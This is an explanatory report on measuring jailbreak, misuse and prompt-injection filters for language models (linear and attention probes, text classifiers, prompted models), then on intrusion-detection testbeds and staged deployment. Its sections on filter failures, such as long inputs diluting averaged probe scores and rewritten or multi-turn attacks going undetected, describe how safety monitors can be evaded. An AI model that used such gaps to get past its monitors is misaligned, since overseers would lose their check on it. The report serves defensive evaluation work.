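Companies that offer language models run classifiers on the models' inputs. Some of these filters look for misuse, including requests for help with a cyberattack and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse such requests. Other filters look for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker has planted in an email, web page or other text that the model processes for someone else. As with intrusion detectors, nearly all the traffic is harmless, and developers mostly test the filters on public datasets that may not resemble it.

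### Three kinds of filter

A text classifier is usually a small language model trained to label prompts as malicious or benign. It needs only the prompt's text, so an operator can put it in front of any model.

A prompted language model can act as a filter without special training. The operator gives a general-purpose model a description of what to look for, adds the user's input and asks for a verdict. This is flexible, but checking every request with a second model of similar size can double the cost.

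A probe is a small classifier that reuses calculations the main model already performs. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. The probe turns these activations into a score. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results. Probes take very little computation to run, but they require access to the model's internals, and each model needs its own probe.

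### Why probes failed on long inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the results informed the filters that Google has since deployed. The team trained mainly on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. But Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories.

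A basic linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens. For an input of *n* tokens, with weights w and activations xⱼ for token j, the score is

s = (1/n) × Σ w · xⱼ, summed over j = 1 to n

Suppose that a filter averages the scores of all tokens in an input and raises an alert if the average is above 0. If harmful tokens score 4 and ordinary tokens score −1, a prompt with 50 of each averages 1.5 and raises an alert. If the same 50 harmful tokens appear in an input of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9997, almost the same as the −1 of an entirely harmless input.

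Using the highest token score instead of the average gives 4 in both cases, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens would have a 0.01 percent chance of raising an alert, and one of 900,000 tokens would have a 59 percent chance.

A compromise is to average over short windows, for example ten tokens, and take the highest average. One odd token then matters less, and the rest of the input cannot dilute a harmful passage. The table compares several designs on long inputs. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others.

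| Filter | Long harmless inputs flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest token score | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Highest token score, 20 scoring rules added together | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Highest ten-token window, with attention | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.2% | 1.3% |
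| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The window design did nearly as well as a probe trained on long inputs, although its own training included none.

### How the Gemini test sets differed from the training data

The training, validation and test sets shared no prompts, and the team deliberately made them contain different kinds of prompts. Ordinary user traffic came from one Google product for training and from another for validation and testing. The validation set's ordinary traffic excluded coding prompts, and the test set's consisted entirely of them. Long inputs, known jailbreaks and automatically rewritten attacks appeared only in the test sets. The team used the validation set to choose thresholds, giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack.

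This is much stricter than a random split, but the team made the long inputs by combining short prompts with code repositories, and a long session with a real user may develop quite differently. They also chose the window design for further study after comparing results on the test sets, so the figures for that design may be slightly optimistic.

The window probe still missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation and 42 percent of automatically rewritten attacks. It also flagged 11 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, though judging by the published percentages, there were only 61 of these. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14 and 21 percent of the attacks, respectively, but flagged 20 percent of the harmless conversations. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the filter.

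The window probe flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary coding prompts and caught 91 percent of short attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1.3 percent of the probe's alerts would be correct, which is a good reason to use it as a first stage. When the probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8 percent of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either filter alone. One such combination did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

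### Thresholds set on curated prompts

The Gemini team set its thresholds partly on real traffic, which academic researchers rarely have. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when developers set thresholds on curated prompts instead. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals and one that measures how unusual the text is. The tests covered four open models and twelve families of jailbreaks.

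Each detector's threshold was set by the usual quantile rule on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, with a target false-positive rate of 5 percent. The detectors were then tested on 500 harmless real-user prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 percent of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. With Llama-2, its false-positive rate on held-out Dolly prompts was close to 5 percent.

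Calibrating on only 200 prompts inevitably introduces some error, but the researchers calculated that chance would rarely raise the rate above about 9 percent. When they calibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat, it raised fewer false alarms than it did with the Dolly threshold, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number.

MTK's reference prompts are part of the explanation. They include 300 Dolly prompts besides those used for calibration, so the detector scored the calibration prompts as unusually safe, which made the threshold too low. This can't be the full explanation, because GradSafe, which does not use Dolly prompts as references, flagged up to 30.4 percent of the ToxicChat prompts.

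The researchers then recalibrated the detectors on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts. MTK's false-positive rate returned to between 3.2 and 5.4 percent. Its average detection rate over the twelve attack families fell from 96.5 to 57.0 percent on Llama-2 and from 93.3 to 74.2 percent on Llama-3. A linear probe showed the same trade-off on all four models:

| Model | ToxicChat false positives, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, ToxicChat threshold |
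|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The detection rates were higher before recalibration because they depended on a false-positive rate that the developer did not intend and would not have noticed on curated prompts. Recalibration lowered the detection rates without making the detectors themselves worse.

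At a stricter false-positive target of 1 percent, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6 percent of attacks on average, although the best average AUROC was 0.962. Detection rates also varied widely between attack families, which the averages don't show. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11 percent of the attacks in one family at a false-positive rate of 5.4 percent and all of them at 7.6 percent. With 500 harmless test prompts, those rates differ by only 11 false positives.

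Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, likewise found that distribution shift often spoiled thresholds before it spoiled rankings.

Changing the reference prompts had less predictable effects. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious references in MTK with examples resembling an attack family that MTK almost always missed on Llama-3. Detection of that family rose from 0.2 to 100 percent, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5 to 72.7 percent. The same change on Mistral lowered detection of the target family from 43.8 to 32.4 percent and of the others from 47.2 to 9.5 percent. A developer who patches a filter against one attack therefore has to retest it on all the others.

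### Holding out whole datasets

Researchers often build a large benchmark for these filters by combining public datasets, then split it at random. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious. A linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation.

Fomin then merged two closely related datasets, leaving 17, and tested on each in turn after training on the other 16. The pooled AUROC fell to 0.912. With three other language models, it fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

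Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a classifier can often label a prompt correctly just by identifying its source. A separate classifier could identify the source from the activations with 89 percent accuracy. Arp and colleagues found the same weakness in collections of Android apps from different stores.

Single-class datasets can't explain the whole drop. The dataset with the largest measured fall in accuracy was half malicious and half benign. Accuracy on it fell from 94.5 percent on its official test set to 69.1 percent when the dataset was held out. Accuracy on another mixed dataset fell only from 97.9 to 96.7 percent.

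Some of the fall in the pooled AUROC may come from ranking the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers together, because their scales may differ. The accuracy figures for individual datasets do not have this problem, although the official test sets and the held-out datasets contain different prompts. Holding out a dataset can also remove the only training examples of a type of attack, as happened with Campos's port scans.

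Fomin tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on the source of its data, and none closed the gap. One of them, removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, lowered average accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset evidently also helps to identify attacks, so developers cannot delete it without losing some accuracy.

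### Comparing the three kinds of filter

Fomin also compared the Llama probe with a prompted version of the same Llama model and two text-based filters from Meta. Fomin tested the probe only on datasets absent from its training, using a threshold of 0.9. An indirect injection is one hidden in outside text, such as an email.

| | PromptGuard 2 | LlamaGuard | Prompted Llama | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
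| Harmful requests detected | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks detected | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Indirect injections detected | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Benign prompts flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

No filter is best in every row, and the false-positive rates differ, so the table does not support a single ranking. LlamaGuard was trained mainly on harmful requests in conversation, which it detects very well. A company worried mainly about injected instructions in emails would choose a different filter than a company running a public chatbot.

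The prompted model's results also depend heavily on its instructions. In a separate test of four wordings, the least sensitive detected 11 percent of indirect injections and flagged 1.4 percent of benign prompts, while the most sensitive detected 93 percent and flagged 18.9 percent. That wording flagged 91 percent of the benign emails in one dataset. An evaluation of a prompted filter therefore applies only to the model and instructions tested, and an operator who edits the instructions needs to test the filter again.

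### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

A text classifier can learn that words such as "system prompt" indicate an attack, although people who build or protect software use them constantly. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested this with 1,472 harmless prompts about security and related subjects, including 872 from public collections and 600 that they wrote to resemble attacks. The best classifier they trained, based on the DeBERTa-v3 model, had an F1 score of 0.988 on the ordinary test set and flagged 1.2 percent of the benign prompts there. It flagged 31 percent of the security-related prompts from public collections and 48 percent of the ones they wrote.

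Next they reformatted 333 of these harmless prompts, intending to keep the meaning the same. The same classifier flagged 72 percent of prompts placed inside a block of structured data, 80 percent of those surrounded by other text and 92 percent of those that followed a prefix that looked like system instructions. An existing detector, DeBERTa-PI, flagged every reformatted prompt.

The 92 percent is not an estimate of the false alarm rate in everyday use. The original classifier already flagged 38 percent of the full set of security-related prompts before any change of format, and nobody knows how common these formats are in real traffic. Independent reviewers also did not check that the added prefix left the meaning unchanged. Still, the result suggests that operators should retest a filter after changing how an application packages its inputs, for example when a chatbot starts to receive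 output from other software.

Changing the threshold would not solve the problem, because about a third of the harmless security-related prompts scored above 0.9, well inside the range for attacks. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three classifiers and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10 percent of the prompts from public collections.

Shire and Kim also added 419 harmless security-related prompts to the training data. The share of specially written prompts that the DeBERTa-v3 classifier flagged fell from 48 to 0.1 percent, but the share of prompts flagged from public collections barely changed, from 31.4 to 31.0 percent. A developer who tested only on prompts written in the same style as the new training data would have thought the problem was solved. Training on prompts more like those in the public collections might help, but Shire and Kim did not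 test this.

### From simulated tools to real ones

Language models increasingly work as agents that run commands and use software tools over long sessions. A filter for agents needs training data that include the output of these commands and tools. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated output is good enough for this training. They work at Reflection AI, which develops the language model Beam. Their probe scores every token as Beam processes it and, unlike a simple linear probe, keeps a running memory of the session.

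Much of the training data came from software that simulates an attacker trying to make an agent misbehave. In some sessions, the agent's commands ran in an isolated environment. In others, the commands never ran, and a language model wrote plausible output for them. Simulating the output takes fewer resources and allows a wider range of settings, but the output can become inconsistent in a long session.

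The team measured AUROC only up to a false-positive rate of 10 percent and rescaled it so that 0.5 is chance performance and 1 is perfect. "Synthetic" in the table means the sessions with the automated attacker.

| Test sessions | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, tools actually ran | Same kind | 0.903 |
| Synthetic, tools actually ran | Simulated tools | 0.892 |
| Synthetic, simulated tools | Same kind | 0.947 |
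| Synthetic, simulated tools | Tools actually ran | 0.948 |
| Deployment and vendor sessions | Synthetic only | 0.698 |
| Deployment and vendor sessions | Synthetic, deployment and vendor | 0.836 |

Simulating the tools made almost no difference to performance. Performance fell more when a probe trained only on the automated attacker's sessions was tested on sessions from deployment and outside vendors. The tasks and the ways people pursue them therefore seem to matter more than whether a command really runs. The comparison between simulated and real tools was also an easier test, because the same software had generated both kinds of session.

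Even 0.836 may overstate how well the probe would perform in a new deployment, because the mixed training data came from the same sources as the test sessions. Alfano and colleagues kept related conversations together when they split the data but, unlike Fomin, did not hold out each source in turn. They leave open whether the probe would transfer to other deployed systems.

With thresholds that flagged at most 5 percent of harmless validation sessions, the full probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages in the main test. Kimi K3, a prompted language model, caught 72.7 percent. The probe also flagged 10.8 percent of harmless passages, compared with 7.2 percent for Kimi K3. Most of these false alarms were in sessions that also contained harm. In completely harmless sessions, the probe flagged 0.8 percent of passages.

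The labels gave the probe some advantage. A language model had labelled both the training and the test data by working through a long series of questions, so the probe could learn the patterns in how that procedure assigned labels. Kimi K3 had a single attempt at each passage. On a separate public set of single requests, Kimi K3 and two other prompted models did better than the probe at low false-positive rates.

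### Whether public chat logs resemble a provider's traffic

The public collections ToxicChat and WildChat are better for setting thresholds than curated instructions such as those in Dolly. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either one, though not exactly. With thresholds set on Dolly, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5 percent target on WildChat. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little, so a few mislabelled attacks probably did not cause the excess.

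Agreement between two chat logs does not show that either resembles the traffic of a company whose customers use agents or submit whole code repositories. The researchers warn that these logs do not represent every deployment, and automatic tools assigned WildChat's benign labels. Traffic also varies within a single provider. Google's team treated a move from one Google product to another as a distribution shift.

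Reflection AI's results show how much the choice of harmless data matters. With the same thresholds throughout, its probe flagged these shares of harmless sessions:

| Source of harmless sessions | Sessions flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-chat, public coding sessions with real users | 0.6% |
| Automated attacker | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan, a security-testing vendor | 19.3% |

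The Gray Swan figure is very uncertain because the published rates imply only about 57 harmless sessions. Even without it, the false-positive rate on the deployment data was about 12 times the rate on the public coding sessions. In Tehabsim and colleagues' study, real-user prompts produced more false alarms than the curated calibration data. Here, the public sessions produced far fewer false alarms than the calibration data, which included difficult security-related work. A public log can therefore make a filter look too strict or too lenient, depending partly on how much of the provider's legitimate traffic concerns security.

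The 6.9 percent false-positive rate is closer to a production rate than any figure measured on public logs, but it is not the rate across all of Beam's users. The published counts imply that 1,459 of the 3,277 deployment sessions in the test, or 45 percent, contained harmful material. No ordinary service would have such a high share, so the sample was evidently selected, and its harmless sessions are probably harder to classify than most. The provider could get a much better estimate by scoring a random sample of live sessions without blocking anyone.

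## Building testbeds that resemble a real deployment

Few organisations would let researchers attack their working computers to test a new detector, so researchers usually use a testbed, an environment with working machines and traffic that stands in for the deployment. Some differences between the testbed and the deployment can let a detector do well in testing for reasons that no longer apply once it is deployed.

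### The DARPA evaluations

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a large testbed to compare DARPA-funded intrusion detectors. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) explains that it simulated the traffic between a fictional Air Force base and the internet. Programs imitated hundreds of programmers, secretaries and managers who sent email, browsed the web and logged in to other computers. A modified version of Linux made a few machines look like thousands. The team used measurements from a small base to set the amount of traffic, the share of each service and how traffic varied over the day.

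Simulation let the team attack machines without disrupting a real base and share the recordings without exposing anyone's email. The team still had to label every packet of every attack, with extensive correction by hand. In 1999, it launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types, mostly against four real computers.

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh objected that nobody had shown that detectors would raise as many false alarms on the simulated traffic as on real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of harmless "crud", such as malformed packets from badly written software, and the published descriptions of the simulation did not mention any.

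The traffic was also light. On the four days McHugh checked, it averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, compared with about 500 for one university building with 100 workstations. Lippmann and colleagues give a daily total of 411 megabytes, or about 38 kilobits per second. If false alarms grow in proportion to traffic, a detector that raises ten a day on the testbed would raise about 130 a day in that building.

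McHugh also pointed out that 85 of the attacks in the 1998 test targeted three machines. A developer could have reduced false alarms by ignoring all other machines, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this.

### A detector that should not have worked

In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) confirmed much of this with a detector they designed to be useless. It reads one byte of the first packet in each incoming connection. During training, it records which values occur, and afterwards it raises an alert for any other value, at most once a minute.

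This detector used the third byte of the sender's address and found 79 of 177 attacks (45 percent) with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the official 1999 evaluation had found between 40 and 55 percent of the attacks they were designed to detect, with up to 100 false alarms. Mahoney and Chan then mixed in real traffic from a university department's server, and the detector found no attacks.

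They counted how many different values some features took in attack-free simulated traffic and in the university's traffic:

| Feature of incoming traffic | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Client addresses | 29 | 24,924 |
| Time-to-live values | 9 | 177 |
| TCP window sizes | 7 | 523 |
| Client programs named in web requests | 5 | 807 |
| SSH client versions | 1 | 32 |

A public web server constantly receives visits from new addresses, so a new address is hardly evidence of an attack. But in the simulation, nearly all new addresses belonged to attackers. Attack packets also often had a time-to-live value one lower than ordinary packets, probably because the team generated the two on different machines.

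The real sample was about four times as large and three years newer, and it came from a server that search engines visited. Some of the difference may reflect the date and the type of server. But the number of simulated addresses almost stopped growing early on, and half of them appeared in the first 0.1 percent of the traffic. In the real data, 53 percent of the addresses first appeared in the second half of the traffic.

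Mahoney and Chan proposed keeping the simulated attacks but adding real background traffic, with its timestamps shifted to match the simulation. If a feature takes r_S different values in the simulation and r_R in real traffic, the number in the mixture, r_M, satisfies

max(r_S, r_R) ≤ r_M ≤ r_S + r_R

The mixture has between 24,924 and 24,953 values for client addresses, almost the same number as real traffic. The method does not help where real data are missing. The university's traffic included no Telnet, an old remote-login service, and went to only one server, so artefacts in Telnet sessions or destination addresses would remain.

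The researchers tried the mixture on five anomaly detectors, four of them their own, and judged whether the feature behind each detection had a plausible connection to the attack. One detector, LERAD, found 87 attacks in the simulation, 49 of them for plausible reasons. In the mixture it found 30, 25 of them for plausible reasons. The other four detectors also found far fewer attacks in the mixture, but a larger share of their detections were plausible. These judgements were partly subjective, and the real traffic contained some attacks, which could have hidden some of the simulated ones.

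In 2003, Mell, Hu and colleagues wrote in *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that there was still no comprehensive and scientifically rigorous way to test these systems. Three of the five co-authors, including Lippmann, had worked at Lincoln Laboratory.

### What a testbed has to reproduce

Background traffic largely determines the false-positive rate. If a testbed lacks a service that the real network uses, the measured rate will probably be too low. Viegas, Santin and Tedeschi (2023), in *Toward a Reliable Evaluation of Machine Learning Schemes for Network-Based Intrusion Detection*, tested the effect of new traffic in a testbed where they could change one thing at a time. A random forest performed about as well as before when familiar services carried new content. Its false-positive rate rose to 13 percent with new services, and it missed 68 percent of new attacks.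 A testbed builder with limited time should therefore cover all the services before varying their content. The background should also include legitimate activity that looks suspicious, such as the vulnerability scans that caused many of the alerts in Illinois.

A testbed's layout and devices affect both its traffic features and the attacks that are possible. The Lincoln network was flat, with no internal divisions, so the team could not directly run the "smurf" attack, which makes many machines on a network send replies to one victim. The team simulated the attack instead, but the simulated packets contained checksum errors that revealed it.

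Simulated users who repeat a few actions make normal behaviour look too regular, so almost anything else stands out. Some datasets also artificially separate benign and malicious traffic in time. El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, list this among the faults of CIC-IDS2017 and its successor. A detector tested on such data may recognise when the traffic was recorded instead of the attack.

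A realistic base rate is the one property that a testbed can usually do without. At one attack a month, measuring recall would take years, so it makes more sense to run many attacks and recalculate precision for the expected base rate. Evaluators also need to correct for an unrealistic mix of attacks, which they can do by weighting the recall for each type by how common it is in practice. The 1998 data, for example, contained 99 denial-of-service attacks and only 64 probes, although probes were by far the most common attacks in practice.

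Short tests miss changes over time. Viegas and colleagues trained a random forest on January 2007 traffic from the same link as MAWIFlow. Its recall had fallen by about 20 percent a month later and by half after five months. However, their labels have the same weakness as MAWIFlow's. Testbed builders have to introduce changes deliberately, for example by updating software and adding services halfway through the test.

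If a testbed leaves out the defences in front of a detector, the evaluation counts detections of attacks that would never reach it in deployment. The Lincoln testbed had no firewall, which made it easier to maintain but let through attacks that many organisations would have blocked. The attacks that remain after filtering may be harder to detect than the average attack, as with malware that reaches detectors on users' computers.

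A sensor's position limits which attacks a detector can find. Only 177 of the 201 attacks in the 1999 test left traces in the recording from inside the base, so a detector using that recording alone could find at most 88 percent of them. A sensor at the network's border would miss attacks between two internal machines. Testing a detector at one position and installing it at another can therefore make its recall look too high or too low.

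Tests on stored files also hide problems caused by heavy load. McHugh recounts an early test in which a monitoring system lost 42 percent of the data when its computer was busy. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset* describes a separate test in which the Air Force Research Laboratory ran detectors in real time on its own testbed.

Delay is still a problem for newer detectors. Zhao and Hassan (2026), in *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied detectors that represent a network as a graph, with machines as points and connections as lines. They replayed recorded events to 18 combinations of detector and dataset, and none could raise alerts as the events arrived. An attack counts fully towards a detector's recall even if the detector finds it only after a long time window has ended and the attacker has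 left.

### Four kinds of testbed

The simplest testbed replays recorded traffic. The evaluator records traffic where the sensor will be placed, inserts attacks with times and addresses that match the recording, and plays everything to the detector at the original speed. The benign traffic is real, and every detector receives the same input. But recorded machines cannot react, so a server in the recording will not slow down during an inserted denial-of-service attack. The attacks may also carry traces of the network they came from.

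An emulated network runs real software on virtual machines or containers, which are lightweight isolated environments on a shared computer. A cyber range is a larger emulated network where people can practise attack and defence. The builder copies the target network's layout, installs its services, scripts user activity, runs attacks and records the traffic.

Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2025), in *ConCap*, present a small, inexpensive emulator that starts on a laptop in under three seconds. The researcher writes one file that specifies the attacking machine, its targets, the network conditions and the label. The software then:

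1. starts a container for each machine
2. sets the bandwidth, delay and packet loss
3. runs the attack and records the packets
4. converts the packets into flows and labels them.

The attacking container only runs attacks, so ordinary traffic cannot be labeled as an attack. The label does not show whether the attack worked, which was a serious problem with CIC-IDS2017. According to Verkerken and colleagues, the flows are equivalent for detection to those from benchmarks and a real smart-home network.

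ConCap mainly supplies attack traffic, which researchers combine with benign traffic from elsewhere. This could recreate the problem that Mahoney and Chan found, because a detector may recognise the containers rather than the attacks. Researchers could check for this by generating harmless traffic in the same containers and counting how much of it the detector flags.

Physical industrial testbeds contain real controllers and sensors, often connected to a small working process such as a set of water tanks. The builders record a baseline of normal operation, then attack the controllers, returning the equipment to its starting state before each new attack. This captures device timing and physical effects that software may imitate badly. These testbeds are expensive, though. It can also be unclear when the "attack" label should end, because a tank may still be overflowing after the attack has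 stopped.

In an instrumented live network, researchers place their own computers among those of real users. They know what their own machines do, and the machines' traffic crosses real equipment under real conditions. However, they cannot safely run every attack there, and they do not know the correct labels for other people's traffic.

| Testbed | Cost | Realism | Labels | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
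| Replayed traffic | Low once recorded | Real benign traffic, but no reactions | Known for inserted attacks only | Exact |
| Emulated network or cyber range | Low for a few containers, high for a large range | Real software, usually scripted users | Known for nearly everything | Close, but timing varies |
| Physical industrial testbed | High | Real devices, small scale | Known start times, less clear end times | Limited by the state of the equipment |
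| Instrumented live network | Moderate, plus permission and supervision | Real network conditions | Known for the researchers' machines | Low, because the network changes |

Evaluators can combine these methods. In one experiment, the team behind netUnicorn, a data-collection platform, used its own machines to generate attacks and added them to traffic recorded at a university's border router.

### Repeated collection with netUnicorn

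Researchers often discover a testbed's faults only after training a model on its data. *In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that makes it easier to collect the data again when this happens. A researcher combines small tasks, such as starting a server or recording packets, and chooses the machines that will run them. They can then move the experiment from a campus to a commercial cloud by changing only a few lines of code.

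The team tested this on password guessing against a web service. It collected training data at the University of California, Santa Barbara, from more than 40 small computers in places such as the library, dormitories and cafeteria. The test data came from machines at three commercial cloud providers. After each round, the team used Trustee to find which features its four models relied on, then changed the data collection.

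| Campus training data | F1 on campus | F1 in the clouds |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 1.00 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Second round, with more varied machines | 0.97–1.00 | 0.61–0.78 |
| Third round, with slower attacks and more varied benign traffic | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |

In the first round, the models relied almost entirely on the time-to-live value, which was the same for nearly all the benign machines on campus. In the second, they relied on the server's initial TCP window size. The third round removed this shortcut too. The campus scores fell as the cloud scores rose, so a developer who selected training data by the campus score would have kept the set that produced the worst results in the cloud.

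Collecting more data in the original way raised the cloud scores to between 0.67 and 0.82. Deleting the suspicious feature from the second round's data worked nearly as well as a third round for the two neural networks, which scored 0.91 and 0.89, but not for the two tree-based models, which scored 0.58 and 0.63. Deleting a feature takes much less work than collecting new data, so it is worth trying first.

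Models trained on attacks from one password-guessing tool, Patator, scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on attacks from another, Hydra. Retraining on both tools raised the scores to between 0.91 and 0.96. The team also collected data with the server in a cloud and the other machines on campus, which raised the scores in the clouds by one to four points.

These are large improvements, but they apply to one kind of attack. Scripts generated the benign traffic in both places, so the cloud environment was a second testbed rather than a working company network. The team also treated the window size as a shortcut partly because the models did badly in the cloud environment, so the test network influenced the training data. A third network, kept out of these decisions, would have given a cleaner estimate. Beltiukov and colleagues do not claim that their method guarantees good performance elsewhere.

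### Checking a testbed against the live network

An evaluator can check a testbed directly if the live network is available for a short time:

1. Record traffic in both places, with the sensor in the same position and the same software to create the flows.
2. Train a classifier to tell testbed flows from live ones, and test it on days that it was not trained on.
3. Inspect the features it uses, and correct the testbed where they reveal a difference that matters.
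4. Run the intrusion detector in both places with the same threshold, and compare the number and causes of its false alerts.
5. Stage the same harmless versions of attacks in both places and compare recall.

Live traffic also changes from week to week, so the evaluator should train a second classifier to tell two live weeks apart. The testbed's traffic does not need to be more similar to live traffic than those two weeks are to each other.

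The accuracy in step 2 has a useful interpretation. Suppose the classifier has accuracy *a* on equal numbers of flows from each place. The share of live flows that it labels "live" is then larger than the share of testbed flows that it labels "live" by

2a − 1

For the best possible classifier, this value is the largest difference between the two places in any group's share of flows. The flows that an intrusion detector flags are one such group, so the detector's alert rates in the two places cannot differ by more than this value. A classifier trained in practice may be worse, and then the true limit is higher.

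Suppose an evaluator collects 100,000 benign flows from a testbed and 100,000 from an office. The time-to-live value is 64 in 90 percent of the testbed flows and 30 percent of the office flows. A classifier that labels flows with a value of 64 as testbed and all others as office is right for 90 percent of testbed flows and 70 percent of office flows, so its accuracy a is 80 percent and 2a − 1 is 0.6. The evaluator finds that the testbed has no routers between its machines and the sensor, and adds some.

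Suppose the testbed now differs from the office only in lacking backups, which make up 1 percent of the office's flows. Even the best possible classifier could identify only the backups as office traffic and would have to guess about the rest. Its accuracy would be 50.5 percent, which most people would take as proof that the testbed is realistic.

As in the earlier backup example, the intrusion detector's false-positive rate rises from 0.01 percent on the testbed to about 0.06 percent in the office, or from 10 alerts to about 60. This is consistent with the formula, since 2a − 1 is 1 percent, a hundred times the intended false-positive rate. The classifier test is good at finding gross artefacts, but only comparing alerts reveals small groups of troublesome flows. Once the evaluator adds backups to the testbed, the detector should raise about 60 alerts there too.

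A difference the classifier finds may also be harmless. Mahoney and Chan found 44 values of one packet-header field in real traffic and 4 in the simulation, but that field did not help detect any of the attacks. Making a testbed match the live network in every respect would waste effort, so evaluators should start with the features the intrusion detector uses.

### Sharing, labels and other organisations

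Organisations can seldom publish live traffic, so other researchers usually cannot repeat a test that uses it, but the instructions for a testbed can be published. A ConCap file is tiny, whereas CIC-IDS2018 takes up more than 400 gigabytes. Repeating the instructions does not produce exactly the same traffic, as Verkerken and colleagues found when they ran four activities 100 times each. Researchers who share instructions should therefore report results from several runs. Some live measurements are also possible without keeping the traffic, as the work on Tor showed.

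Uncertain labels are harder to deal with. Mahoney and Chan found 33 suspicious web requests in their real traffic and may have missed others. Evaluators can partly work around this by measuring recall only on attacks they stage themselves and having analysts examine every alert on the remaining traffic. This gives a reasonable estimate of the false-positive rate, but it misses real attacks that raised no alert.

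A testbed that fits one organisation may still be a poor guide for another. Zhao and Hassan compared six detectors on four datasets: campus gateway traffic with scripted attacks added, data from Los Alamos National Laboratory that included test attacks carried out by people, data from a simulated company network, and the corrected CIC-IDS2017. A simple detector without the usual graph model did best on two of the datasets, and a different graph-based detector did best on each of the other two. Zhao and Hassan warn against treating any single dataset as a substitute for deployment.

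How evaluators process the traffic can matter as much as where it comes from. In the same study, changing the length of the time window altered average precision by a mean of 38 percent in relative terms. An organisation that copies someone else's testbed therefore has to use the window and flow settings of its own monitoring system.

Verkerken and colleagues argue that research can be valuable without imitating a real deployment, which is fair for studies of how a detector works or why it fails. They add that anyone who intends to deploy a detector has to evaluate it on the network it will monitor. Organisations can share attack scenarios fairly easily because many of them face the same attack tools. But each needs its own benign traffic, including traffic from backups, scans and old software, to find out how many false alarms the detector will raise.

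## Measuring a classifier while it is in use

A testbed contains only the traffic its builders knew about, so an operator also has to measure a new detector on the live network. The safest way to start is shadow deployment, in which the detector scores live inputs and records its decisions while the existing defences keep running unchanged. Wrong decisions at this stage don't interrupt anyone's work or send alerts to analysts.

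### From shadow deployment to full use

| Stage | What the detector does | What the operator records | What would stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow deployment | Scores all traffic without affecting it | Scores, model version, processing delay, analysts' verdicts on a sample of would-be alerts | More alerts than the team can review, alerts that come too late, or missed test attacks |
| Limited release | Sends analysts alerts from a random tenth of the machines | Verdicts, minutes per alert, undecided alerts, users' complaints | Precision well below the shadow figure, a growing backlog, or disrupted work |
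| Full use | Covers every machine and may block traffic | The same, plus regular audits of unflagged traffic | A breach of the same limits, after which the operator restores the previous version |

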